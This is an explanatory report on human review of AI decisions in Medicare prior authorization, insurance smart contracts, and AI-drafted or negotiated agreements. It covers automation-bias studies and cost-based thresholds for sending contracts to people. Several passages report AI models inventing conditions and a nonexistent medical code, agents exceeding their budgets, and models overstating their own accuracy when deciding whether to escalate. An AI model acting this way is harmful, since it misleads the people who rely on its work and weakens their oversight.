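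Under Medicare's WISeR model, six companies review prior authorization requests and may use AI to do so. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. The patient's doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. If the doctor treats the patient without requesting authorization first, a clinician checks the claim before Medicare pays.

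The weakness is that the companies reviewing treatment requests receive a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse one. If a company's share for refusing a $2,000 treatment were $200, it would earn nothing for approving the treatment and would still have to pay for the review. American appraisal rules, by contrast, bar appraisers from having a stake in the property they appraise.

CMS has tried to offset this incentive. A company loses its payment if its refusal is overturned, and CMS audits decisions and pays less for inaccurate or late work. But these safeguards work only if someone challenges the refusal or CMS audits it. If a company wrongly refused 100 of these treatments and doctors got 40 of the refusals reversed, it would still earn $12,000 from the other 60 unless an audit found them.

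The pilot began badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies within three months. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although its agreement allowed three days for an initial decision. CMS learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Even if that is true, patients benefit little from a clinician's careful review if they are never told the result.

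The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain the letters and other records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), written for the group, finds widespread delays, denials and reports of harm to patients. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous". Hanson is more cautious because the letters do not establish that anyone lost needed care. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, some procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

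There is better evidence that the pilot reduced treatment. Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, in which case requiring a clinician to review refusals would not help their patients.

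In July 2026, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end Medicare's prior authorization pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to end it.

### Why the cost of treatment does not matter

None of these rules sets a minimum sum. They all use a decision-type trigger, and the decision is a refusal on medical grounds.

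| Rule | What triggers the review | Who must review | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or reducing care as medically unnecessary | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | None |
| Medicare Advantage | An expected refusal, full or partial, on medical necessity | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise | None |
| WISeR | Any refusal, and any claim where the doctor did not ask first | A licensed clinician | None |

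In California, a health plan needs a clinician's decision to refuse a $90 blood test, while software alone might approve a $400,000 gene therapy. This makes sense for protecting patients, because price is a poor guide to the harm of going without care, and the blood test could be the one that finds a cancer.

The nearest equivalent to a denial in a contract is a term that takes something away from the patient. A regulator could require a person to review any AI-drafted term that limits a patient's right to sue, share of costs covered or choice of doctor, whatever the contract is worth. Unlike a denial, such a term can go unnoticed, which is also a problem with any threshold based on complexity.

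### Refusals in 1.2 seconds

The best-known evidence that a required review can become a formality comes from the insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna's PxDx system, which checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures the company would accept for each diagnosis. If a test or procedure was not on the list for the patient's diagnosis, the system sent the claim to a Cigna doctor to deny, and doctors could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

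Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on these claims over the two months. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the same period. Cigna could have avoided most of that work by paying the cheapest claims without review, but it would have paid for some tests it considered unnecessary.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI. It said nobody went without care because it used the system for common, low-cost tests and procedures that patients had already received. The distinction between denying payment and denying care is fair, although a patient could still receive an unexpected bill. The case also shows a limit of value thresholds, since requiring review only above $1,000 would have exempted most low-cost tests.

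This kind of review would be hard to defend under SB 1120, which requires the clinician to consider the patient's history and circumstances. An inspector could compare the number of denials a doctor signed with the hours they worked. But a doctor could leave each file open for three minutes and still accept the software's answer, and doctors are as prone to automation bias as anyone.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue. A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. Families allege that UnitedHealth cut off care based on the algorithm's predictions and that patients won more than 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions. Reed Smith's *CMS confirms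 Medicare Advantage organizations may use AI in making coverage* (2024) notes that in November 2023, the month the families sued, members of the House of Representatives urged CMS to examine such algorithms.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims but let them pursue UnitedHealth for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The families point out that the insurance documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. If they win on that point, an insurer could owe its customers human review because its contract promised it, even where no statute requires it. Neither the Minnesota ruling nor the one in California was a final judgment.

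### Turning Medicare rules into smart contracts

AI can also write the software that decides what an insurer pays. *Using Large Language Models for Generating Smart Contracts for Health Insurance* (Kang, Van Woensel and Seneviratne, 2024) tested this with smart contracts, programs on a shared digital ledger that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. People had written the coverage rules, and the AI only had to translate them into code. But if the program controls payment, a mistranslation can change what the patient receives.

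The researchers gave five language models available in late 2023 three passages from Medicare's official benefits booklet. The passages covered osteoporosis injections, antibody treatment at home and drugs after an organ transplant. For each passage, each model had to summarise the rules, express them as formal logic in two specialised languages, write tests for a smart contract and write the contract itself. All three researchers graded the results and settled disagreements by discussion.

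GPT-4 Turbo did best. Its summaries were good, with only minor problems, but its contracts got worse as the rules became more complicated.

| Coverage rule | Did the contract include every condition? | Were the conditions correct? | Did it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis injections | Minor problems | Minor problems | Yes |
| Antibody treatment at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transplant drugs | Major problems | Major problems | Yes |

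The last column is the most worrying, because the transplant contract ran despite leaving out much of the policy. Someone who only checked that the program worked would have approved it. The omissions included the 36-month limit on cover for some kidney patients and the switch to a different part of Medicare when the usual one does not pay.

A subtler error affected the osteoporosis contract. Medicare covers the injection if the patient's fracture results from osteoporosis after the menopause. The program checked that the patient had a fracture and that she had something related to osteoporosis, but not that the two were connected. A woman with osteoporosis who broke her arm in a car crash might have qualified. Similar faults appeared throughout, including in the contract for antibody treatment.

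The models also invented details. In one of the formal languages, GPT-4 Turbo added conditions about inpatients and outpatients to the transplant rule and cited a medical code that does not exist. The researchers also count a reference to co-insurance in the transplant contract as an invention. That is debatable, because some patients must pay 20% of the approved amount under the policy, which is what co-insurance usually means. The program still calculated the cost incorrectly.

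Newer models write much better code, so these results are weak evidence of how often an AI system would make such errors today. They are more useful for deciding what a reviewer should check. A person who knows Medicare but not programming could correct the plain-language summary before the model writes any code, and the researchers suggest a similar step for future work. A programmer could then test the contract with invented patients, such as the woman in the car crash. Both checks should come before publication, because nobody can edit a smart contract once it is on the ledger.

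A complexity threshold would suit this task better than a value threshold. Each payment might be only a few hundred dollars, but a mistake in the program would be repeated for every patient. An insurer could require a full review whenever a policy contains time limits, exceptions or links to other coverage, all of which appeared in the transplant rule.

### Agreements between hospitals and doctors

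The US federal physician self-referral law, usually called the Stark Law, already restricts agreements between hospitals and doctors. It is meant to stop hospitals from paying doctors for sending them patients. A doctor who has a financial relationship with a hospital generally may not refer Medicare patients there for hospital care, scans and certain other services unless the relationship fits an exception.

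The exception for independent doctors who provide services to a hospital requires a signed, written agreement that lists the services and lasts at least a year. The parties must set the pay in advance. The pay may not exceed fair market value, roughly what the hospital would pay a doctor who sent it no patients, and may not depend on the doctor's referrals. The law does not require a written contract for employed doctors, but their pay must also reflect fair market value.

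The Stark rules let a hospital pay a doctor up to $5,000 a year for services, a limit that rises with inflation, without a written agreement or pay set in advance. The pay must still be at fair market value and cannot depend on referrals. The limit applies to the total for the calendar year, so splitting the work into several agreements does not avoid it. Above the limit, the hospital needs another exception, and usually a signed contract, but the law does not require independent review of the contract.

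An AI system that drafts contracts between hospitals and physicians could expose a hospital to losses far larger than a contract's value. Suppose it offers a cardiologist $60,000 a year to run a department when the fair market value is $40,000. If she refers patients for services that bring in $3 million from Medicare, the hospital may have to repay that money, even if nobody meant to reward her for referrals. If human review were required only for contracts that pay at least $100,000, this one would not be reviewed.

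A required review fits most naturally just before the hospital signs. The hospital could add up everything it pays a doctor in a year and send any agreement above a set total to a reviewer. It could also require review, whatever the sum, if the pay rises with the number of procedures or exceeds the usual range for the specialty. Many hospitals already commission outside valuations of doctors' pay, and the reviewer should see one before looking at the AI's figure.

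The Stark Law would not normally apply to a contract for surgical gloves, because the supplier is not a doctor. For those purchases, a hospital would have to base a review threshold on the limits it sets on staff purchasing authority, adjusted for how many orders an AI agent can place in a day.

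## How well human reviewers catch errors in AI-made agreements

A review threshold sends a contract to a person, but it prevents harm only if that person notices what is wrong. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 50 of every 1,000 contracts and reviewers catch 60% of these errors. They will find 30 and approve the other 20 contracts with the errors still in them.

Good figures on how often human reviewers catch errors in AI-made agreements are scarce. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that New York's court rules and professional guidance on lawyers' use of AI require careful human review without evidence of how often it works. Williams also found that some studies measure how often particular legal AI tools fail, but not how easily a reviewer would notice the failures. The best available evidence comes from tests of AI drafting and bargaining, and from experiments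 on people doing similar checks in courts and hospitals.

### How often AI drafts go wrong

In 2025 the best AI tools began to match lawyers at writing first drafts. LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with human lawyers on 30 real-world drafting tasks. According to LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), the lawyers produced a reliable draft 56.7% of the time, compared with 70% for the best lawyer and 73.3% for the best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each did all 30 tasks, the tool produced one more reliable draft than the best lawyer and failed on eight tasks.

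In a February 2025 benchmark, lawyers outscored every AI tool at redlining (marking up changes to a contract), according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). That result is now out of date because newer models are much more capable. In a later Stanford study, law professors judged answers to contract law questions without knowing who had written them. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 12.1% of other professors' answers, according to LeoDex's *Stanford Study*. However, answers to questions are easier to judge than contract drafts, and LeoDex is a secondary source.

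A firm that drafts thousands of contracts may prefer a small model because it is cheaper. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) tested four small models on 22 kinds of clause, such as confidentiality and termination. The study designed each request to test for one of 34 possible failures and rated each clause by its worst defect, so that good grammar could not make up for an unlawful term. Of nearly 9,000 clauses, 24% were ready to use and 23% were problematic or potentially unenforceable. Only seven clauses fell into the most dangerous category.

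GPT-5.4 Nano wrote high-risk clauses 12.8% of the time, compared with 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Consumer contracts were worse than contracts between businesses, often because their clauses protected the company too much. A typical fault in business contracts was a cap on the provider's liability without the usual exceptions for fraud and breach of confidentiality. Such a clause reads well, so a hurried reviewer could easily overlook the missing exceptions.

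These rates probably overstate everyday errors, because the requests targeted known weak points. Three AI models did the scoring, including one that was being tested, and people checked only about a tenth of the results. But even a much lower error rate per clause would matter. If each of a contract's 20 clauses had an independent 2% chance of a serious defect, about a third of such contracts would contain at least one.

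Little is known about how people use AI to draft contracts outside such tests. Nenadic (2026), in *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting*, says that wealthy clients still want a law firm's approval for high-stakes deals, and that a Florida man who used ChatGPT to sell his home hired a lawyer to review the contract. These people are in effect using the value of a deal to decide whether it needs human review.

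### How well AI agents bargain

A negotiating agent can break its instructions, or follow them and still get a poor deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain with each other over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller. The researchers gave buyers five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost, so walking away was sometimes the right choice.

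Depending on the model, buyers went over budget in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, and sellers accepted less than their cost in 0.3% to 7.9%. The worst models, GPT-3.5 and a small Qwen model, were already old or weak in 2025. Separate software that enforces limits would block nearly all of these errors.

Poor deals within the budget are harder to stop, because a reviewer who sees only the final price and the budget would find nothing wrong. Some buyers revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. Others settled early when they had plenty to spend. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget than at the most favourable one. Against the same strong seller, the weakest buyers paid about 2% more than a strong buyer did, a difference of roughly $30,000 on an average deal of $1.4 million.

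In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone to approve them. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5.

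Opus earned sellers $2.68 more on average than Haiku for the same item and saved buyers $2.45, in a market where the average price was about $20. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People did not notice the difference, rating Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

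One agent bought a volunteer the same snowboard he already owned. He would surely have refused the deal if the agent had asked him first, because he knew what he owned, but he didn't know what a better agent would have paid. A hospital manager approving an agent's purchase of surgical gloves would likewise need recent prices from other suppliers to spot a bad deal. But the volunteers were trading small personal items, and a professional buyer might have been more suspicious.

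### What reviewers find

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often reviewers caught errors in a task that resembles contract review. Companies that buy unpaid debts ask the Los Angeles court to rule in their favour when the debtor does not respond. Court staff spend about four minutes checking each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. In a sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim filed too late. The court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the researchers studied.

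The researchers then gave similar files to 66 law students who had received 80 minutes of training. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. In half of the reviews, the student had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it.

| What the defect should have led to | Defective cases | Detection rate without AI | Detection rate with AI |
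|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| A corrected claim | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The students also worked about a quarter faster with the assistant. It helped most clearly in finding claims for too much money, where students caught 17 of 18 with it and 11 without it. For the most serious defects, the improvement from 73% to 82% was one extra case.

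The students also raised false alarms. Without AI, they reported a defect of the most serious kind in 18% of the cases that had none, and with AI in 9%. If reviewers with the same rates as the students without AI checked 1,000 contracts, of which 20 had serious defects, they would find about 15 of the 20 and hold up around 176 good contracts. A firm that saw mostly false alarms might soon press its reviewers to approve more.

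Contracts could well be harder to review than the court files. The students had a checklist, but a loan agreement for a hospital scanner may have a defect nobody has listed, or two reasonable clauses that conflict. Defects were also fairly common in the court files. If they are rarer in contracts, reviewers may stop looking for them. But an experienced bank lawyer should know more about loan agreements than a student knows about debt claims after 80 minutes.

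Experience does not guarantee accurate review. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) asked lawyers and billing specialists to approve or reject law firms' invoices under a client's billing rules. Experienced lawyers decided correctly at most 72% of the time, while the best AI model reached 92%. The researchers work for Onit, which sells software for this task. Invoices are also much simpler than contracts, and the percentages include correct approvals, so they do not measure the share of errors caught.

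Omissions are particularly hard to catch. A reviewer can compare the price in a contract with the supplier's quotation, but a missing clause leaves nothing on the page to check. For standard agreements, a list of expected clauses would reveal many gaps. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, which may be true of unusual agreements.

Redoing the AI's work would remove most of the reason for using it. Mik (2026) argues in *Contractual Deepfakes* that language models save time in writing a contract but not in reading it, so checking and repairing a generated contract can cost more than adapting a trusted template. Her claim that these models cannot reason is out of date, but her point about reading time still holds when a person has to read everything. A firm could reduce the cost by having its AI system start from an approved template and show the reviewer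 only the changes.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

A person reviewing an AI-drafted contract sees the system's answer before forming their own, so automation bias may lead them to accept an error they would have noticed if they had worked without the draft. Earlier cases in finance, such as appraisals that confirm the agreed price and the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings, suggest this danger but do not show how large it is. Researchers can measure it in medical experiments by deliberately giving wrong advice and comparing the results.

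In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

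*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested doctors from several medical institutions who knew about AI's weaknesses. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Half received sound advice, and the other half received advice with serious errors in three of the six cases.

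AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%. The 11.6-point gap is averaged over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 23 points lower on those. The doctors could ignore the AI, much as a manager can refuse to sign a contract.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone. A more accurate AI system therefore does less damage overall, even if its users trust it too much. But its remaining errors may be harder to catch, because people have less reason to expect them.

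Asking the AI to explain its answer does not reliably help reviewers catch errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a misleading answer often failed to improve their own, and seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The law students in Los Angeles did better, catching most of their assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted an error that students working alone avoided. Their assistant quoted the court file, so they could check its answer against the source rather than judge how convincing its reasoning sounded. An AI system that drafts contracts could similarly link each price and date to the email or term sheet it came from.

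### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. These rules depend on people's ability to spot and correct an algorithm's errors, and he believes the evidence shows that people mostly cannot. The rules then give officials and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed systems. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who approved the decision rather than those who built or bought the system.

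Green's argument applies to contracts. Suppose a lender uses AI for 1,000 loan agreements a year, without review, and 50 contain serious errors. A new rule requires a person to approve each agreement, and the lender now feels safe enough to use AI for 3,000. At the same error rate, 150 contain serious errors. If reviewers catch 60% of those, 60 still reach customers, 10 more than before the rule.

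The rule's value depends on what the lender would have done without it. If the lender would have used AI for all 3,000 agreements anyway, the reviewers spare 90 customers from a harmful contract, and the rule is worth having unless the reviews cost too much. Green's objection is strongest where a regulator or board allows the system only because humans review its work.

Green was also writing about government algorithms, some of which predict things that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A contract reviewer can often compare the document with what the parties agreed. The students' results suggest that people can do this kind of checking reasonably well when they have time and a clear list.

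Green proposes that institutions show that a system is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before using the system. Williams takes a similar view of legal practice, where he thinks institutions substitute procedures for evidence. He cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents containing material the AI had invented, even though the law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently.

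### Training, time limits, test errors and a second AI

Training is the most common response to automation bias, but doctors in the Pakistani trial were still susceptible to it after 20 hours of training. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. People may learn more from encountering AI errors than from a course. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across invented legal citations said they checked AI output more often. But it's also possible that they found the invented citations because they already checked more.

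The evidence for minimum review times is weaker. The law students had up to ten minutes per file and found most of the serious defects, while court staff with about four minutes missed all six in the sample. But the students also had a checklist and knew researchers were watching. A proper test would give randomly chosen reviewers different amounts of time for the same contracts. A minimum would at least rule out reviews as short as those in Cigna's PxDx system.

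A firm could also plant errors in some of the contracts it sends for review and record how many its reviewers catch. The medical trials measured doctors' performance this way, but did not test whether regular checks of this kind keep people alert. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is probably between 46% and 74%. The firm would have to include missing clauses as well as wrong ones, keep the tests rare enough that reviewers behave normally, and withdraw each test contract before anyone signs it.

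The evidence for a second AI reviewer is more direct. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in earlier tests, along with a traffic light for each case, coloured according to accuracy ratings from three AI models of different families. These doctors scored significantly higher than the other half. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, but both would be easy to copy in a contract system.

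An AI reviewer can perform poorly if a firm gives it only a contract and a rulebook. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) checked five confidentiality agreements against 95 of a company's guidelines. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was right 76% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms. A program that approved everything would have scored 86.5% without catching any violations. The researchers, who work for Fujitsu, raised accuracy to 93.4% by asking the model narrow questions, such as whether a deadline was longer than ten days, and letting fixed rules decide the result. On a smaller set, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85% with the plain guidelines.

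More recent models still miss points that experts would raise. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested AI review on clauses from Japanese model contracts, using the official commentary as the answer key. An Anthropic Opus model covered 48% of the commentary's points. Some of the commentary's points were probably minor, and a good lawyer working without it would not have raised them all either.

An AI reviewer's diligence can also depend on its instructions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check drafts that contained figures from company accounts. Almost every review checked either all of the figures or none, and the model switched between the two near the point where its instructions made checking worthwhile. In one experiment, the model looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure 20 times, and it corrected the figure each time. A bank that tells its AI reviewer that errors are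 rare and checks are expensive may therefore get no checking at all. It would do better to require a check of every figure and to use a reviewer from a different model family than the one that wrote the contract, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

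## How a regulator could set the threshold

A regulator setting a value threshold for AI-generated contracts would have no existing figure to copy. It could borrow features from rules that already send some transactions to a person for review, then calculate the amount from the cost of a review and the harm it is likely to prevent.

### Existing rules side by side

Only the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) entries in the table deal with AI agents' transactions. The others are looser comparisons.

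| Rule or practice | What triggers the check | Who sets the trigger | Who checks, and when | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB's draft practices | A transaction above "a certain value" | The firm | One or two people, before payment | The agent acts alone and leaves an audit trail |
| FCA's approach | Whatever the firm decides | The firm and its senior managers | Whoever the firm chooses, at any stage | The firm still answers for the result |
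| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision about a person by software alone | EU legislators | An employee, afterwards and usually on request | No right to review under this article |
| US property appraisals | A home loan above $400,000 | Federal banking agencies | A licensed or certified appraiser, before the loan | A cheaper evaluation |
| US loans to bank insiders | A loan above $500,000 | Federal Reserve | The bank's board, before the loan | Usually the bank's ordinary approval |
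| US market access rule | Orders beyond a financial limit | The broker | Software, before the order reaches the market | The order goes through |
| Insurance authority limits | A large sum insured or a listed feature | The insurer | A senior underwriter, before cover starts | The agent or junior underwriter accepts the risk |
| California's SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or reducing care as medically unnecessary | State legislators | A qualified clinician, before the refusal | The plan can approve the care |

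The insider rule covers a bank's loans to people such as its own directors, who might otherwise press junior staff for generous terms. According to Orrick's *Fed, FDIC propose raising insider lending thresholds* (2026), the Federal Reserve proposed in July 2026 to raise the $500,000 threshold and index it to economic growth and inflation. The trigger combines a sum with a warning sign, the borrower's position in the bank. A rule for AI-generated contracts could likewise set a lower sum for riskier counterparties.

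The appraisal and insider rules are the only ones in which a regulator sets the amount and a person must act before the money moves. Both concern loans, whose value is easy to state. In trading and commercial insurance, where transactions vary more, firms choose their own limits. A regulator that wanted a single figure would probably do best to start with a standard type of agreement, such as equipment leases.

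### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a review pays depends on five quantities:

- *V*, the value of the contract;
- *p*, the chance that it contains a serious error;
- *s*, the share of the value that such an error costs;
- *d*, the detection rate;
- *c*, the cost of one review.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *s* × *V*. The reviewer removes a share *d* of that loss, so the review saves more than it costs when *p* × *s* × *d* × *V* is greater than *c*. The threshold for *V* is therefore *c* / (*p* × *s* × *d*). The inputs below are invented.

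| Case | Cost of review | Chance of error | Share lost | Detection rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contract | $300 | 2% | 20% | 50% | $150,000 |
| Weak reviewers | $300 | 2% | 20% | 10% | $750,000 |
| Equal harm to outsiders | $300 | 2% | 40% | 50% | $75,000 |
| Complex contract | $2,000 | 10% | 40% | 40% | $125,000 |

For a standard contract worth $100,000, the expected loss is $400. A reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents $200 in losses on average, which does not justify spending $300 on the review. For a $200,000 contract, the review prevents $400 on average, which is more than it costs.

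Weak reviewers raise the threshold to $750,000. A $500,000 contract is no safer as a result, but reviewing it is no longer worth the cost because the reviews hardly work. The firm would usually do better to improve its reviews than to stop paying for them. If more time and a checklist doubled the cost of a review to $600 but brought the detection rate back to 50%, the threshold would fall to $300,000.

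If the chance of error and the share lost could each be half or twice the estimate, the threshold for a standard contract could be anywhere from $37,500 to $600,000. A regulator should treat the calculated threshold as a range and choose a round number within it.

The cost of a review should also include false alarms. If reviewers wrongly held up 18% of sound contracts, as the law students did without AI, and each false alarm cost $500 to sort out, the average cost of a review would rise from $300 to about $388. The threshold would rise to about $194,000.

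The formula also uses average losses, which suits a bank that makes thousands of contracts. If a single bad lease could bankrupt a clinic, the clinic should choose a lower threshold than the formula gives.

### Published rules for handing cases to a person

Researchers on selective automation, in which software handles some cases and passes the rest to people, have derived very similar rules. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives one for software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements. Under this rule, a person should check a figure if the cost of checking, plus the expected loss from errors that remain, is less than the expected loss from accepting the figure unchecked. With the quantities above, that condition reduces to the same formula. The paper is theoretical and does not test the rule on real documents.

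A simpler version uses the AI system's confidence in its own answer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that if the human reviewer is always right, the system should send a case to the reviewer when its chance of being correct is below 1 minus the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $300 and an error costs $6,000, the system should act alone only when it is at least 95% confident. If an error costs $200,000, it must be at least 99.85% confident. Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, this one rises with the cost of an error.

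However, the rule fails if the system misjudges its accuracy. The researchers tested eight language models on records of human decisions, including loan approvals. In 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition, the model overestimated how often it was right. In others, the model underestimated its accuracy, as GPT-5-mini did by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications.

Telling a model the penalty for mistakes did not always help. When the researchers told a small Qwen model that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of a review, it chose correctly whether to send a case for review 63.9% of the time, up from 62.0%. Letting it reason at length as well raised this to 78.8%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it chose correctly almost every time when the researchers gave it a figure for the accuracy of its predictions, but only about 84% of the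 time without one. Current models may judge their own accuracy better, but a firm would still need to measure it independently.

Shankar S, an individual who replied to the FSB's consultation, objected to triggers such as a low confidence score. He argued that oversight should be independent of the system it oversees, and the system itself produces the score.

A firm can depend less on an agent's confidence by using several triggers for human review. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stops an agent if its confidence is too low, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so even a confident agent cannot sign a contract above the limit on its own.

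### Harm outside the firm

The main reason for a regulator to set the threshold is that firms do not bear the whole loss from an error. If an error costs customers as much as it costs the firm, the share lost doubles from 20% to 40% and the threshold falls from $150,000 to $75,000. A firm that considered only its own losses would skip worthwhile reviews of contracts worth between $75,000 and $150,000.

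Under American appraisal law, the banking agencies judge the risk to lenders and the CFPB judges the risk to home buyers. A regulator of AI-generated contracts could similarly calculate one threshold based on the firm's losses and another based on everyone's losses, and publish both.

Some harm doesn't depend on the contract's value. If a faulty supply contract delays an operation, the patient suffers equally whether the contract was worth $5,000 or $500,000. If a contract has a 2% chance of error and review catches half of all errors, a fixed harm of $30,000 per error justifies a $300 review by itself. Every contract of that kind would then need a review, whatever its value. The rule would in effect be a decision-type trigger, the form that American rules on refusing medical care already take.

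### How regulators choose sums in practice

For appraisals, the American banking agencies relied on house prices, past losses and the share of lending that each change would exempt, rather than on a formula like this. The Federal Register records that the 1994 increase exempted an estimated 77% of the money lent, well above the 35% exempted in 2019. Two respondents objected that the old $250,000 threshold was arbitrary to begin with. The agencies replied, in effect, that experience had shown it to be safe.

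AI-generated contracts have no such history, so a regulator would have to create one. It could set a low threshold for the first year and require firms to report how many errors their reviewers found, what each would have cost and how long the reviews took. The share of planted errors that reviewers caught in test contracts would give the detection rate. The regulator could then put the measured figures into the formula and check how many contracts, and how much money, each possible threshold would exempt from review.

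The regulator should do that check separately for different kinds of firm. The 2019 appraisal change exempted an estimated 72% of home loans nationally but 91% in rural areas, where homes cost less. A single threshold for AI-generated contracts could likewise require human review of most of a large hospital's spending but hardly any of a village clinic's.

### Complex agreements

Complexity changes every input except the contract's value. In the example, an unusual financing agreement costs $2,000 to review because it needs a specialist. The chance of a serious error rises to 10%, the loss doubles to 40% of the contract's value, and reviewers catch only 40% of errors. The resulting threshold is $125,000, slightly below the $150,000 for a standard contract.

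The difference is small only because of the numbers used here. If reviewers caught only 20% of the errors in complex agreements, the threshold would be $250,000, higher than for simple ones. Greater complexity therefore doesn't always justify a lower threshold. When agreements are both risky and hard to review, it may be better to bar AI systems from concluding them.

A complexity threshold also needs signs that software can measure, and people can find ways around most of them.

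| Sign of complexity | How software could measure it | How someone could avoid the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | Compare the text with an approved template | Register the unusual wording as a new template |
| Unlimited liability | Look for a missing cap | Add a cap so high that it has no effect |
| Long commitment | Read the end date | Use a one-year term that renews automatically |
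| No way to cancel | Look for a cancellation clause | Add one with a fee equal to the remaining payments |
| Many linked documents | Count attachments and cross-references | Move terms to a web page |
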